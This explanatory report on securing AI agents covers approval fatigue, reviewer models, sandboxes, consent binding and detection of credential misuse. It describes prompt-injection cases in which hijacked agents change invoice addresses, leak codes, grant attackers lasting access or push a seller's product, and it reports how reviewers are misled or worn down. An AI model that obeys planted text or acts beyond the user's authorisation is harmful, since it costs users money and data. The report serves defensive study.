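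A reviewer model can judge whether an action fits the task. It might flag delivery terms as unrelated to invoice settings, even if Ruth never wrote a rule about them. It could also help with the setup guide, where she can't list the steps in advance. But it sometimes blocks actions that fit the task and approves ones that don't, and the planted text that misleads the agent may mislead the reviewer too. Ruth also can't know beforehand which actions it will approve.

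Many systems combine fixed rules with a model's judgment. ConLeash applies fixed rules to a model's description of each action, so a wrong description can lead to a wrong decision. An "ask" rule is also fixed, but it leaves the decision to the user, who may be tired.

Fixed rules seem best for the few actions that users can name and would badly regret, such as payments to new accounts, deletions, password changes, and giving outside programs new access. A model can then decide on ordinary steps within those limits and add caution of its own. For example, ChatGPT refused to send an e-mail that imitated a common injection, although Michael and Roesner, as its users, had asked it to. A wrong refusal like this is annoying, but a wrong approval can cost the user money. It therefore seems reasonable to let a model add questions but not skip ones the user has chosen to receive.

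This would set different limits for each of Ruth's three requests. The summary would run without access to her accounts. The card reader setup could change settings, but would stop before sending data to a new address or connecting another program. The payment would go ahead if she had paid that account before. Otherwise, the agent would show her the account number and where it came from. The accounting service could add its own check if it received a trustworthy record of her task along with the agent's request.

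## When should an agent stop and ask?

Ruth could set her agent to ask before every action. It would then ask about the change to her invoice settings, but perhaps only after forty questions about opening pages and filling in boxes, while a customer waits at the till. Each question gives her another chance to stop an unwanted action, but also makes her a little less likely to read the next one.

### Approval fatigue

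People approved software's requests without much attention long before approval fatigue became a problem with agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises the older research. Few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. Browser warnings worked well or badly depending on their design, so people don't ignore every warning. Agents add a difficulty, because the information a user needs to judge an action may lie outside the action. A new e-mail address in a settings box looks harmless to Ruth unless she knows that it came from a supplier's page.

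Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives a figure of 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. An attentive user who wants 97 of every 100 actions the agent proposes will approve 97. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than individual actions. But plans also give people more to object to, and a developer can reject one just because another approach would be neater. To measure carelessness, researchers have to see what people do when approval would be a mistake.

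Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. The testers didn't know what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

This is fairly direct evidence of approval fatigue, but the testers had no projects of their own to lose, and those who reached 50 requests may have differed in other ways, such as working faster. Anthropic also published the result while announcing that a model would take over most approvals. Fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, since about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

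People also respond to frequent questions by turning them off. By mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed its permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests bypassed.

### Approval in 290 incident reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to people's files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. In the worst cases, agents wiped whole drives or leaked credentials.

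Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, so the agent acted without asking. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. Some reports involved both problems, so the counts add up to more than 105.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many uninformative questions drive people to approve everything automatically. This is plausible, but some users may have turned approvals off just to save time. The reports also can't show how often approval works, because someone who refuses a bad command has nothing to report. The model's own behaviour contributed to 168 reports and the software around it to 218, so user review was not the most common cause. Only 21 reports involved prompt injection, so most of this evidence concerns agents that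 went wrong without an attacker.

### When a question is worth asking

A simple rule can illustrate when asking helps. Let p be the chance that the user doesn't want the action, L the loss if it goes ahead, d the chance that the user refuses an unwanted action when asked, and c the cost of asking. Without a question, the expected loss is p × L. With a question, it falls to p × L × (1 − d), but the user also pays c. Asking is therefore worthwhile when:

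p × L × d > c

Suppose one action in a thousand is unwanted and would cost Ruth $500, so p = 0.001 and L = $500. Let c be $0.08, the value of about eight seconds of her time at $36 an hour. Yan's participants who answered every question spent about that long on each one. If Ruth would refuse a quarter of unwanted actions, each question prevents $0.125 of expected loss and is worth asking. If she would refuse only 5%, each question prevents $0.025, which is less than it costs to ask.

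With these numbers, asking breaks even at d = 0.16. Anthropic's testers were just above that early in their sessions and well below it after 50 requests. Ruth might do better or worse, but we can't treat d as fixed.

Asking a user more questions can leave her less protected. Her agent might take 100 actions in a day, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unwanted. Ten of them could cost her $500 each if unwanted, and the other 90 could cost her $5 each.

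| | Agent asks about the 10 | Agent asks about all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Ruth refuses an unwanted action (d) | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Expected loss prevented | $1.25 | $0.27 |
| Cost of asking | $0.80 | $8.00 |

The drop from 0.25 to 0.05 is an assumption, but a much smaller drop would have the same effect. The 90 minor actions put so little money at risk that asking about everything prevents less loss once d falls below about 0.23.

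*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer of 125 coding actions who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets worse. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones went ahead, compared with 42% when the software sent the reviewer only the 64% of actions it rated riskiest. Turan stresses that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and isn't a finding about real people. Turan also simulates an attacker who wears the reviewer down with harmless requests first. Asking about fewer routine actions made this attack harder but didn't prevent it.

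The rule leaves out some harms, such as the trouble Ruth causes herself by refusing an action she wanted. It also requires a value for p, which is hard to estimate when there is an attacker. One action in a thousand may be unwanted on average, but the chance is far higher when the agent is reading a page with planted instructions. Software could treat p as higher when an agent opens an account unrelated to the task just after reading outside text, as Ruth's did.

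### Asking only about consequential actions

The simplest way to ask less often is to ask only when L is large. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft made a similar recommendation in a US government consultation, arguing that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. In the same consultation, Perplexity and Anthropic identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

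People may disagree about which actions are consequential, though. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions from three points of view. It labeled 87 as safe when simulating a "pragmatic" reviewer, but only 45 when simulating a "cautious" one. Real users presumably differ too.

An agent may also need to ask about an action that carries little risk. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether agents recognise that they lack permission, even when they know all the facts and the action is harmless. For example, if Ruth's agent correctly works out that another delivery firm would suit her better, it should still ask her before telling her current supplier.

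### Letting a model decide

A reviewer model can check every action without getting tired. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules allow some actions immediately, and a reviewer model checks the rest. It makes a quick decision first and reasons at more length only about the actions it flags. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the pages the agent has read. Text planted in those pages therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, although it can still influence what the agent proposes.

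Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that most Claude apps would follow. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan. For many users, a model now answers most of the questions they used to answer themselves.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 requests to cancel jobs, delete old files or branches, and restart services. Most of the requests were deliberately ambiguous, and the targets the user had authorised were next to similar ones that the agent was supposed to leave alone. The table compares their results with Anthropic's. A miss is an action that auto mode wrongly allowed, and a false block is one that it wrongly stopped.

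| Test | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 10,000 real actions | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% | Not measured |
| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues: all 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Ji and colleagues: the 160 actions the reviewer model checked | 70.3% | 31.9% |

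Anthropic's 17% comes from cases in which an agent had overstepped during ordinary work, while the 81% from Ji and colleagues comes from a stress test built around the limits of what the user had authorised. The gap therefore doesn't show that either team made a mistake, and Ji and colleagues say the two rates aren't directly comparable. The 17% is also imprecise because it is based on only 52 actions, and the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

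Some of the false blocks may have been sensible. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) notes that holding back may be right when a user's authorisation is ambiguous. Ji and colleagues tested one agent model in April 2026, and a newer version of auto mode may do better. But their results are a good reason not to rely on a reviewer to work out what a vague request covers. Ruth would be safer naming the invoice than asking her agent to "sort out the old ones".

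Neither the 17% nor the 81% measures prompt injection attacks. For those, Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with no approvals or automatic checks, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop, and the test is weak evidence of how well it works. Zero failures in 72 scenarios would also be compatible with a true failure rate of about 4%. Willison would like more independent confirmation.

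OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer called Auto-review. In the same test, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against it, and OpenAI has since released a new version. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that, in OpenAI's own synthetic tests, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's request and 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories of attack. They also report that testers sometimes misled it into approving commands, and they don't expect it ever to provide guarantees.

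Reviewer models look much better when compared with a tired person. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while the testers blocked 143. The testers refused only six of the 116 that auto mode let through, so a user who checked everything it approved would have stopped few additional dangerous commands in that experiment.

But Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews each action, and still recommends personal review for high-stakes systems. Michael and Roesner object that users often have little or no control over the reviewer, even when it is the only alternative to constant questions. Sharing a reviewer also adds a risk, because an action that gets past it in Ruth's account will probably get past it in many others, whereas text that fools Ruth may not fool her neighbour.

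### Confining the agent

An agent can work without asking in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage it can do by letting it reach only certain files and services. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have required a question to the user, but the reviewer model approved 713 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask in three. Anthropic's sandbox reduced Claude Code's permission requests by 84%, according to Ji and colleagues.

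Sandboxes don't protect whatever is inside them, and they can block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found that poorly fitting sandboxes contributed to 41 of their 290 reports. If a sandbox repeatedly blocks a user's normal work, the user may turn it off.

Confining the agent would help Ruth less with setting up the card reader than with a summary, because the setup requires changes to the account she wants to protect.

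### Acting first and undoing later

An agent could also act without asking, provided the user can reverse its actions. Zhong and colleagues built a system for this, YoloFS, which sits between a coding agent and the user's files. It has three parts:

- YoloFS stores the agent's changes separately. The agent sees the changed files, but the originals stay as they were until the user reviews the changes and accepts them. The agent can't accept them itself.
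- After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. If the agent sees damage it didn't expect, it can go back to an earlier snapshot.
- YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens certain files, such as those holding credentials, because nobody can undo a leak. The question names the file, and the user can turn the answer into a lasting rule.

The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine-looking command secretly did damage, such as deleting source files. Claude noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it treated the damage as a normal part of the task, but the original files were still intact and a user could have rejected the changes. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed an average of 0.4 user decisions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, with nearly the same success rate.

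A program answered the questions in these tests, so the tests don't show whether a person would have caught the remaining three. The projects in the 11 tasks also had at most 41 lines of code, which made an unexpected change easy to spot. After hours of real work, the final review could cause the same fatigue as the questions it replaced.

In the asking rule, an undo reduces L only if someone notices the problem. Suppose Ruth can fully reverse a $500 loss but has only a one-in-seven chance of noticing it, about the rate at which people noticed anything odd in the HAT-Lab experiment. Her expected loss is still about $430. Storing changes until she accepts them would help more, because nothing would take effect if she failed to look. The accounting service could similarly wait a day before using a new invoice address.

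Some harms are beyond any undo:

- **Disclosure.** Ruth can change a stolen password, but she can't make an attacker forget the customer details in her invoices.
- **Messages and posts.** She can delete or correct them, but people may already have read them or acted on them.
- **Payments and contracts.** A bank or court might reverse one, but no button in the agent's software can.
- **Deletion without a backup.** In the filesystem reports where the outcome was known, 23% of cases ended in total loss of the data and 17% in partial loss.

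Undo therefore suits drafts, files with saved copies, and settings that haven't yet had any effect. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission requests should show whether the user can reverse an action. Ruth could then see which requests deserve her attention, as long as a hijacked agent didn't supply the label.

### What current products ask about

Most browser agents ask before making a payment, leave it to the user or refuse to make it. The table combines Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, and OpenAI's description of ChatGPT agent as quoted by AARP.

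| Agent | Asks the user first | Refuses, or leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Changing permission settings, granting authorisations, entering potentially sensitive information | Refuses purchases, trades, new accounts and permanent deletions, among others |
| Gemini in Chrome | Sending messages, changing the user's data, submitting forms, scheduling events, opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data | May leave to the user: final payment steps, accepting terms of service, new accounts |
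| ChatGPT agent | Purchases, e-mails and other actions with real-world consequences | Refuses high-risk tasks such as bank transfers |

Only Anthropic promises to ask these questions in every permission mode. Google says Gemini "aims to" ask. OpenAI combines its confirmations with a watch mode on certain sites, and warns that its safeguards don't eliminate all risks. Google says its assistant Gemini Spark asks before every browsing task. That is too early to catch an attack on a page the agent hasn't opened yet.

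Not all of these lists clearly cover the change to Ruth's invoice address. Gemini should ask about it because the agent changes her data and submits a form. Claude would ask only if an e-mail address in that box counted as sensitive information, and ChatGPT only if the change counted as consequential. If the agent's own model makes that judgment, an attacker who has hijacked it may also be able to influence whether it asks. A hijacked agent carries out instructions from e-mails or web content even though Anthropic's guide forbids Claude to do so.

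Software outside the model can enforce a stop more reliably than the model can. Google Cloud says Chrome itself requires human approval before the agent finalises a contract, submits a financial transaction or sends a mass e-mail. But the browser still has to recognise which button completes a payment.

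## What makes a confirmation trustworthy?

A confirmation is useful only if the user can learn from it what the agent is really about to do. Suppose Ruth's agent had stopped before pressing "Save" and asked, "Update invoice settings to match the new delivery terms?" She might well have said yes, because the question sounded like part of her task and left out that copies of her invoices would go to a stranger.

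### Four requirements

Ruth could rely on the question if it met four requirements:

- It states the real action and its consequence. Here, that means showing the new address and saying that copies of future invoices will go to it.
- Its text doesn't come from the agent, which may be hijacked. Other software has to read the details from the action itself.
- Only Ruth can answer it. If the question appears in a window where the agent can click, the agent might press the approval button itself.
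- What runs is what she approved.

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) sets out nearly the same conditions and calls them "consent integrity". The idea comes from digital signatures and hardware wallets, which are small devices that hold cryptocurrency keys and have their own screen to show owners what they are about to sign. Agents make the conditions harder to meet because the program that normally writes the confirmation request may be the one under attack.

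Many familiar confirmations meet only some of these requirements. A one-time code on Ruth's phone doesn't show what she is approving. A notification can show this, but the agent may have written the text. A "yes" typed into the agent's chat could come from anyone who can write there. *I-HITL* (2026) therefore requires the person's answer to go to something trusted that the agent can't access or imitate.

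What runs can also differ from what the user approved. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found that this was possible in four of the eight agent systems where they could measure it.

### How software binds consent to one action

Consent binding is a technical guarantee that the software executes only the action the user saw and approved. Designs differ in detail, but most follow roughly these steps:

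1. Software outside the agent writes the proposed action in a fixed form, which lists what the agent will do, to whom, with which values, and when the approval expires. It uses a standard order and spelling, so that the same action always produces the same text.
2. The software builds the question from this form and shows it to the user.
3. It calculates a digest, a short code that depends on every character of the form. Any change produces a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two forms with the same one.
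4. If the user approves, their device signs the digest together with an identifier for this request. Anyone can calculate a digest, but only the device holds the signing key.
5. Just before the action runs, the software checks the signature and the expiry time, compares the digest with that of the action about to run, and marks the approval as used. If any check fails, nothing runs.

Kodathala and colleagues built a system of this kind, called ASU. It runs on a separate computer the agent can't reach and uses a passkey on the user's phone to sign. After the user approves, ASU executes its own stored copy of the action. If the agent sends different details, ASU rejects them.

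Whether a confirmation can be trusted depends largely on what the fixed form includes. Lecture slides from UT Austin use the example of an agent publishing a make-up quiz. According to the slides, "Approve deployment" is not enough, so the approval names the student, the opening and closing times and the exact questions, and applies only if nobody has attempted the quiz yet.

A form can be exact and still refer to something that changes. If Ruth approves an e-mail to "all customers" and her assistant then adds twenty names to the list, the agent will send the e-mail to people she didn't have in mind. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent. The paper proposes trying out a risky action without committing it, then attaching the user's approval to the effect they saw. In Ruth's case, the form would list the actual recipients.

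Kodathala and colleagues also used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that ASU runs only what the user approved. The proof assumes that the user decides from the trusted part of the question, that an attacker can't register a device before the user does, and that the page displays the question accurately. When any one of these assumptions was removed, Tamarin found an attack. The assumption about the display matters in practice because a phone signs the digest without showing what it stands for, so the user sees only what the page shows.

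### €40 to account A

Suppose Ruth's agent proposes paying €40 to account A, which belongs to her timber supplier. Her phone asks, "Pay €40.00 to account A, once, before 14:05?" She approves, and the phone signs the digest. The agent then sends a request with a different account number. (The digests in the table are invented and shortened.)

| | What Ruth approved | What the agent requests |
|---|---|---|
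| Amount | €40.00 | €40.00 |
| Payee | Account A | Account B |
| Valid until | 14:05 | 14:05 |
| Digest | 7c1e… | e509… |

The digests differ, so the payment doesn't run, even though the amount is right and Ruth's approval is genuine and recent. To pay account B, the software has to ask her again, in a question that names account B. *Provable Authority* (2026) applies the same rule to bank transfers, where a changed account number produces a different digest and requires a new decision.

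The same check would stop a payment of €400 to account A. If the agent tries to use the approval for a second €40 payment to A, the digest matches, but the software refuses because Ruth approved only one payment. After 14:05, the software refuses even the first payment.

If the attacker changes the account number before the software asks Ruth to confirm, the confirmation request shows account B, her phone signs a digest for account B, and every check succeeds. She is then protected only if she notices the wrong number. The software could help by pointing out that she has never paid this account.

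### Confirmations built from the real action

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a confirmation for browser agents. Before the agent submits a form, the browser reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form. It ignores the button's label and the agent's description, since a web page can influence both. The browser then shows these details on a card outside the web page, where the page can't alter them, with "Deny" as the most prominent choice. If the user approves, the browser checks the recipient and amount again as the form goes out.

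The card also shows a warning if the user never mentioned the recipient or amount, or if they only asked for information and the agent is trying to submit something. Ruth's case would meet both conditions, because her request didn't mention the new address and she asked for a summary.

The researchers tested the card on 13 attacks and 11 ordinary tasks, all on web pages they had built:

| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
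|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Summary taken from the page's button label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

The test used a simulated user instead of people. This user refused every action that carried a warning, and the browser's second check stopped an attack that swapped the recipient after approval. In about a quarter of the attack runs with the card, the agent never attempted the harmful action. The 0% therefore shows that the card and the second check together stopped every attack the agent did attempt, provided the user heeds the warnings. Real people may not heed them. In the HAT-Lab experiment, people reported something odd in only a quarter of tasks even after an alert had interrupted them. Irshad and colleagues attribute the whole improvement over the ordinary confirmation to more accurate information, but the simulated user with the ordinary confirmation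 never saw a warning, so the warnings may explain much of the improvement.

The card didn't wrongly block any ordinary task, but in those tasks any outside recipient or amount came from the user. When Ruth sets up her card reader, the right values come from the guide instead, so the card might warn her about genuine steps.

Tests of ASU isolate the effect of the displayed text more clearly. Kodathala and colleagues used AgentDojo, a collection of simulated agent tasks and injections, and had the agent lie about what it was doing. A simulated approver compared what it was shown with the user's task. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw the agent's description and 3% of the time when it saw a card based on the real action. The attacks that still succeeded with the card all used actions that the system's rules allowed without asking.

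ASU's card also included the agent's explanation, in a box marked as untrusted. When a simulated approver believed this explanation, the card was no better than the agent's description, and attacks again succeeded 54% of the time. Removing the box reduced the success rate to 5%. Designers could reasonably leave out the agent's explanation, at least for payments and account changes.

Language models also caught more attacks with the card. Fifteen models caught 98% of attacks when shown the card, compared with 30% when shown the agent's description. In one case, the agent had added an outside recipient to an e-mail without mentioning it. All 15 models approved the e-mail when shown the description but refused it when shown the card. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when shown the card, compared with none when shown the description. Most of these refusals occurred because the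 test messages contained placeholder text that looked wrong.

Kodathala and colleagues say their simulated approvers and models provide no evidence about people. In their tests, asking for approval on a phone was no safer than asking on the computer, but this was almost inevitable because the tests never tampered with the computer's display. In simulations of a tired user, an agent that sent many requests still got an unwanted action approved 45% to 60% of the time. Limits on how often an agent asks are therefore needed even when its questions are accurate.

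### When the real action is hard to read

A user can check a payment by its amount and payee, but may not be able to understand a command on a developer's computer even when the software displays it exactly. Weng's prototype tries to work out what each command would do. It lists any dangers it finds, such as deleting files, and marks whatever it can't work out as uninspectable. Commands it classifies as harmless run without the user's approval.

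Weng tested the prototype on two public collections of commands. The first lists 1,330 ways of abusing ordinary programs, and the prototype flagged 90.0% of them. It named a specific danger for 405 commands (about 30% of the collection) and marked the rest of the flagged commands as uninspectable. Every command it missed ran through a program on its list of trusted tools.

The second collection contains 28,798 examples of normal use. The prototype asked about 95.9% of these and marked 87.0% as uninspectable, mostly because the program wasn't on the trusted list. It asked about normal commands slightly more often than abusive ones. Warnings that named a specific danger were more informative, since apparently only about 9% of normal commands produced one. Trusting more programs would reduce the questions but let more abuse through, and Weng doesn't claim to have avoided this trade-off.

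The prototype refused all three actions that changed after approval, as it should if it compares digests correctly. Weng assumed a trusted display and a barrier that forces every action through the checker, but built neither. Without that barrier, a hijacked agent could act without asking the user to confirm.

### Who holds the signing key

A signature proves little if the agent can use the key by itself. Threshold signing divides the key into shares, so that several parties have to cooperate to sign. *Guardian* describes a cryptocurrency wallet with three shares, held by the agent, a human, and a program that checks payments against set rules. Any two of them can sign. The program contributes its share only after a payment passes its checks, which *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) calls a cryptographic veto. In tests, a typical signature took 1.1 seconds.

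A hijacked agent can't sign anything alone in this design. But in normal operation the agent and the rule-checking program sign together, and the human may not hear about the payment. If Ruth's rules allowed any payment under €50, a hijacked agent could send €40 to account B with a valid signature. To prevent this, the rules would need to name the accounts the agent may pay, or require Ruth's approval for new ones.

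Locking the key inside special hardware has a similar limit. The hardware stops an attacker from copying the key, but *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) notes that it can't distinguish a request the user wanted from one an attacker planted. In tests with three models, the full system reduced successful injections from 18.1% to 0%. The paper attributes the drop to asking a human whenever nobody had committed to the content in advance.

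Companies can confuse signing with approval even without agents. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (2026) gives the example of a business where two officers have to approve a transfer, but the signing key is held entirely by other people, who have no authority to approve payments. The business needs to check both the signature and the officers' approval.

### Payment rules and signed mandates

European banks already apply a form of consent binding. Under the EU's rules for remote electronic payments, the payer has to see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code becomes invalid if either changes. Ruth's €40 example is essentially this rule applied to an agent.

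A confirmation that shows only the amount and payee describes a payment well but leaves out most of what matters in an e-mail, such as its text or an extra recipient. Kodathala and colleagues tested such a confirmation with a simulated approver who sometimes missed things. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 6% for the full card.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in 2025, uses signed mandates to record what a user has authorised an agent to buy. A mandate can cover more than a single payment, so it needs more limits than the European rule provides. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) examines what happens when such a mandate is used with a cryptocurrency wallet, which signs a separate object to release the money. Everything the wallet displays may be true and still not tell the user what the signed object lets other people do.

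For example, Ruth's mandate might allow one payment of €40 this week. If the wallet's object names the supplier and the €40 but sets no total, someone might collect €40 several times. If it has no time limit, someone might collect the money next year. The paper proves that the wallet's object has to limit the recipient, the total amount and the time of execution to stay within the mandate. It also provides a program that a wallet could run before signing to check these limits in microseconds.

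A mandate can stop an unauthorised payment only if the bank or wallet compares the payment with it. Otherwise, the mandate only provides a record to examine afterwards. *HDP* (2026), another design for signed records of what a person authorised, leaves enforcement to other software.

Broader approvals also increase the damage a careless answer can do. ASU lets users tick "allow similar", which fixes the recipient but allows smaller amounts and different wording. In one simulated attack that tried to extend an approval to a new recipient, this option reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to 0% for a fairly attentive approver but raised it from 30% to 70% for a careless one, because a single "yes" also covered later actions.

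### Showing the consequences

What an action does can depend on things that aren't in the request. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project, it deletes only files that the computer can recreate. In another, the project's own instructions make the same command delete the source code and its history, so nobody could tell from the command alone what it would delete.

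A system called Caper runs the agent's command in a sandbox with no internet access before anyone approves it. Caper records which files the command changed, whether it read any passwords or keys, and where it tried to connect. A reviewer model receives a short report of these effects and compares them with the user's task. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

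On 682 programming tasks with a hidden danger, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode. On 102 tasks where an ordinary-looking tool secretly damaged files, harm occurred in 7.8% with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with the other systems. Each of these tasks had a twin with the same command but a harmless tool, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the twins. Wu and colleagues built the second set of tasks themselves, and each system attempted each task only once.

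A person might find such a report useful too, but the study tested only models. Caper also can't preview effects outside the sandbox. It can report that a command tried to contact a server, but not what the server would have done. Ruth's software can't copy her accounting service to try out a new setting, so the service would have to supply the preview, perhaps a sentence saying that copies of all future invoices will go to this address.

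Previewing a single action can still miss harm that builds up over several actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent follows a planted instruction and copies the raw invoice data into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The user allows e-mail, the auditor is the right recipient and the file name looks normal, but sending the report would break the user's instruction.

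The researchers' solution, which they call a ledger, repeats the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, and states how earlier steps contributed to it. The wording comes from software that tracks where each file's contents came from. Eighty volunteers used one of four confirmations to judge six harmful and six harmless requests each:

| Confirmation | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
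|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

This is some of the only evidence on how real people respond to more accurate confirmations, and it is mixed. People who saw exact details approved fewer harmful requests, but they still approved more than two-fifths of them. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The log and the ledger contained the same facts, and the difference in their results could easily be due to chance. People also took about twice as long with the ledger as with the short description, so the ledger probably suits a few important decisions better than routine ones.

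The ledger can show only what its tracking software finds. In a separate test, the software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it blocked actions without asking anyone, the share of harmful actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. For a clear rule such as "summary totals only", blocking seems better than asking the user to judge the request.

Approving each value separately has the same weakness. *PerMIT* (2026) requires the user to have typed or accepted the exact values in any sensitive action, but acknowledges that an agent may combine separately approved values in a way no one has reviewed.

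### When the agent was steered to recommend a bad choice

Suppose Ruth asks her agent to find a new delivery firm. One firm has planted instructions on its website, and the agent recommends that firm, giving reasons that suit her business. Her phone then shows a request to approve a 12-month contract at €90 a month. The confirmation meets all four requirements: the request is accurate, the agent didn't write it, only Ruth can answer it, and the agent signs the same contract she approves. She may still have agreed to a poor deal because the firm's instructions influenced the agent's advice.

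*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of influence. A seller could write only about its own product and knew nothing about the user. The seller's text directed the agent to promote the product using the user's needs and history, which the agent could legitimately access. The seller didn't change any facts about the product or gain access to the user's data.

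GPT-5 acted as the agent, and six language models played the users. Each user could choose among three products or reject the agent's suggestion. In the three simulated environments, the planted text raised the share of users who chose the seller's product by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points. The share rose for all six models in every environment.

Some of these choices may have been good, since the product always met the user's basic requirements and was better than the alternatives in a third of cases. In another third, it was worse in quality and cost. The study also can't show whether real people would be harder or easier to persuade than language models.

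A confirmation could show Ruth that the recommendation relied on the firm's own website, along with the prices of two competitors. She could also state what matters to her before the agent starts looking, and have ordinary software compare the firms on those points. Checking the agent's claims for accuracy wouldn't be enough, because an agent can steer someone effectively by telling them only true things. In the experiment, correctly matching the product to the user's needs did more to win approval than adding detail.

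## How can misuse of a user's credentials be detected?

A confirmation prompt can't protect users from actions the agent's software takes without one, such as the change to Ruth's invoice address. Somebody then has to discover the misuse from the traces it left, which depend on whether the attacker only steered the agent, obtained a copy of a credential, or had the agent set up access for someone else.

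### Live sessions, leaks and new access

When an agent misuses a live session, it does what the attacker wants in an account where the user is already signed in, so no credential leaves the user's control. In a leak, the agent reveals a password, login code, cookie or access token, and the attacker uses it from somewhere else. An agent can also create lasting access that works without the agent or the password, for example by approving an access grant for the attacker's program or adding a rule that forwards the user's mail.

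The table shows who could notice what. It follows from how sessions, tokens and grants normally work, so individual services may differ.

| Case | The service | The agent's software | The user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a live session | A valid session on the usual device, perhaps doing something unusual | Every page and action, but not whether the user wanted them | The result, such as an odd order |
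| Leaked secret or token | Perhaps an unfamiliar device or location | The secret leaving in a message or form, unless the agent disguised it | Perhaps a new-device alert or an unrequested code |
| New lasting access | The change that created it, then normal-looking use | The click that created it and the page the agent had just read | A new entry among connected programs or forwarding rules |

One attack can combine these. Comet misused a live Gmail session to leak a login code, and Ruth's agent misused a live session to give an attacker lasting copies of her invoices.

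Misuse is hardest for a service to detect when an agent acts within a live session. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) points out that web security checks assume the user performs each action and sees each page. Ordinary login alerts don't help either, because nobody logs in. A leaked credential is easier to detect because the attacker has to use it from another machine. New lasting access is easiest to detect when the agent creates it, because that leaves a clear record. After that, the service sees an approved program using its own valid token.

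### An agent that approves access

Hossen measured how easily an agent creates lasting access in two scenarios. In the first, the user asked for a summary of a page, and a planted note led the agent to a second site where an outside program was requesting access to the user's account. In the second, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The planted note supplied a webhook, a web address to which a service automatically sends notices of events, in this case the account's billing events.

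The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in June 2026.

| Test | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planted note, no defence | 73 | Unauthorised access completed in all 73 |
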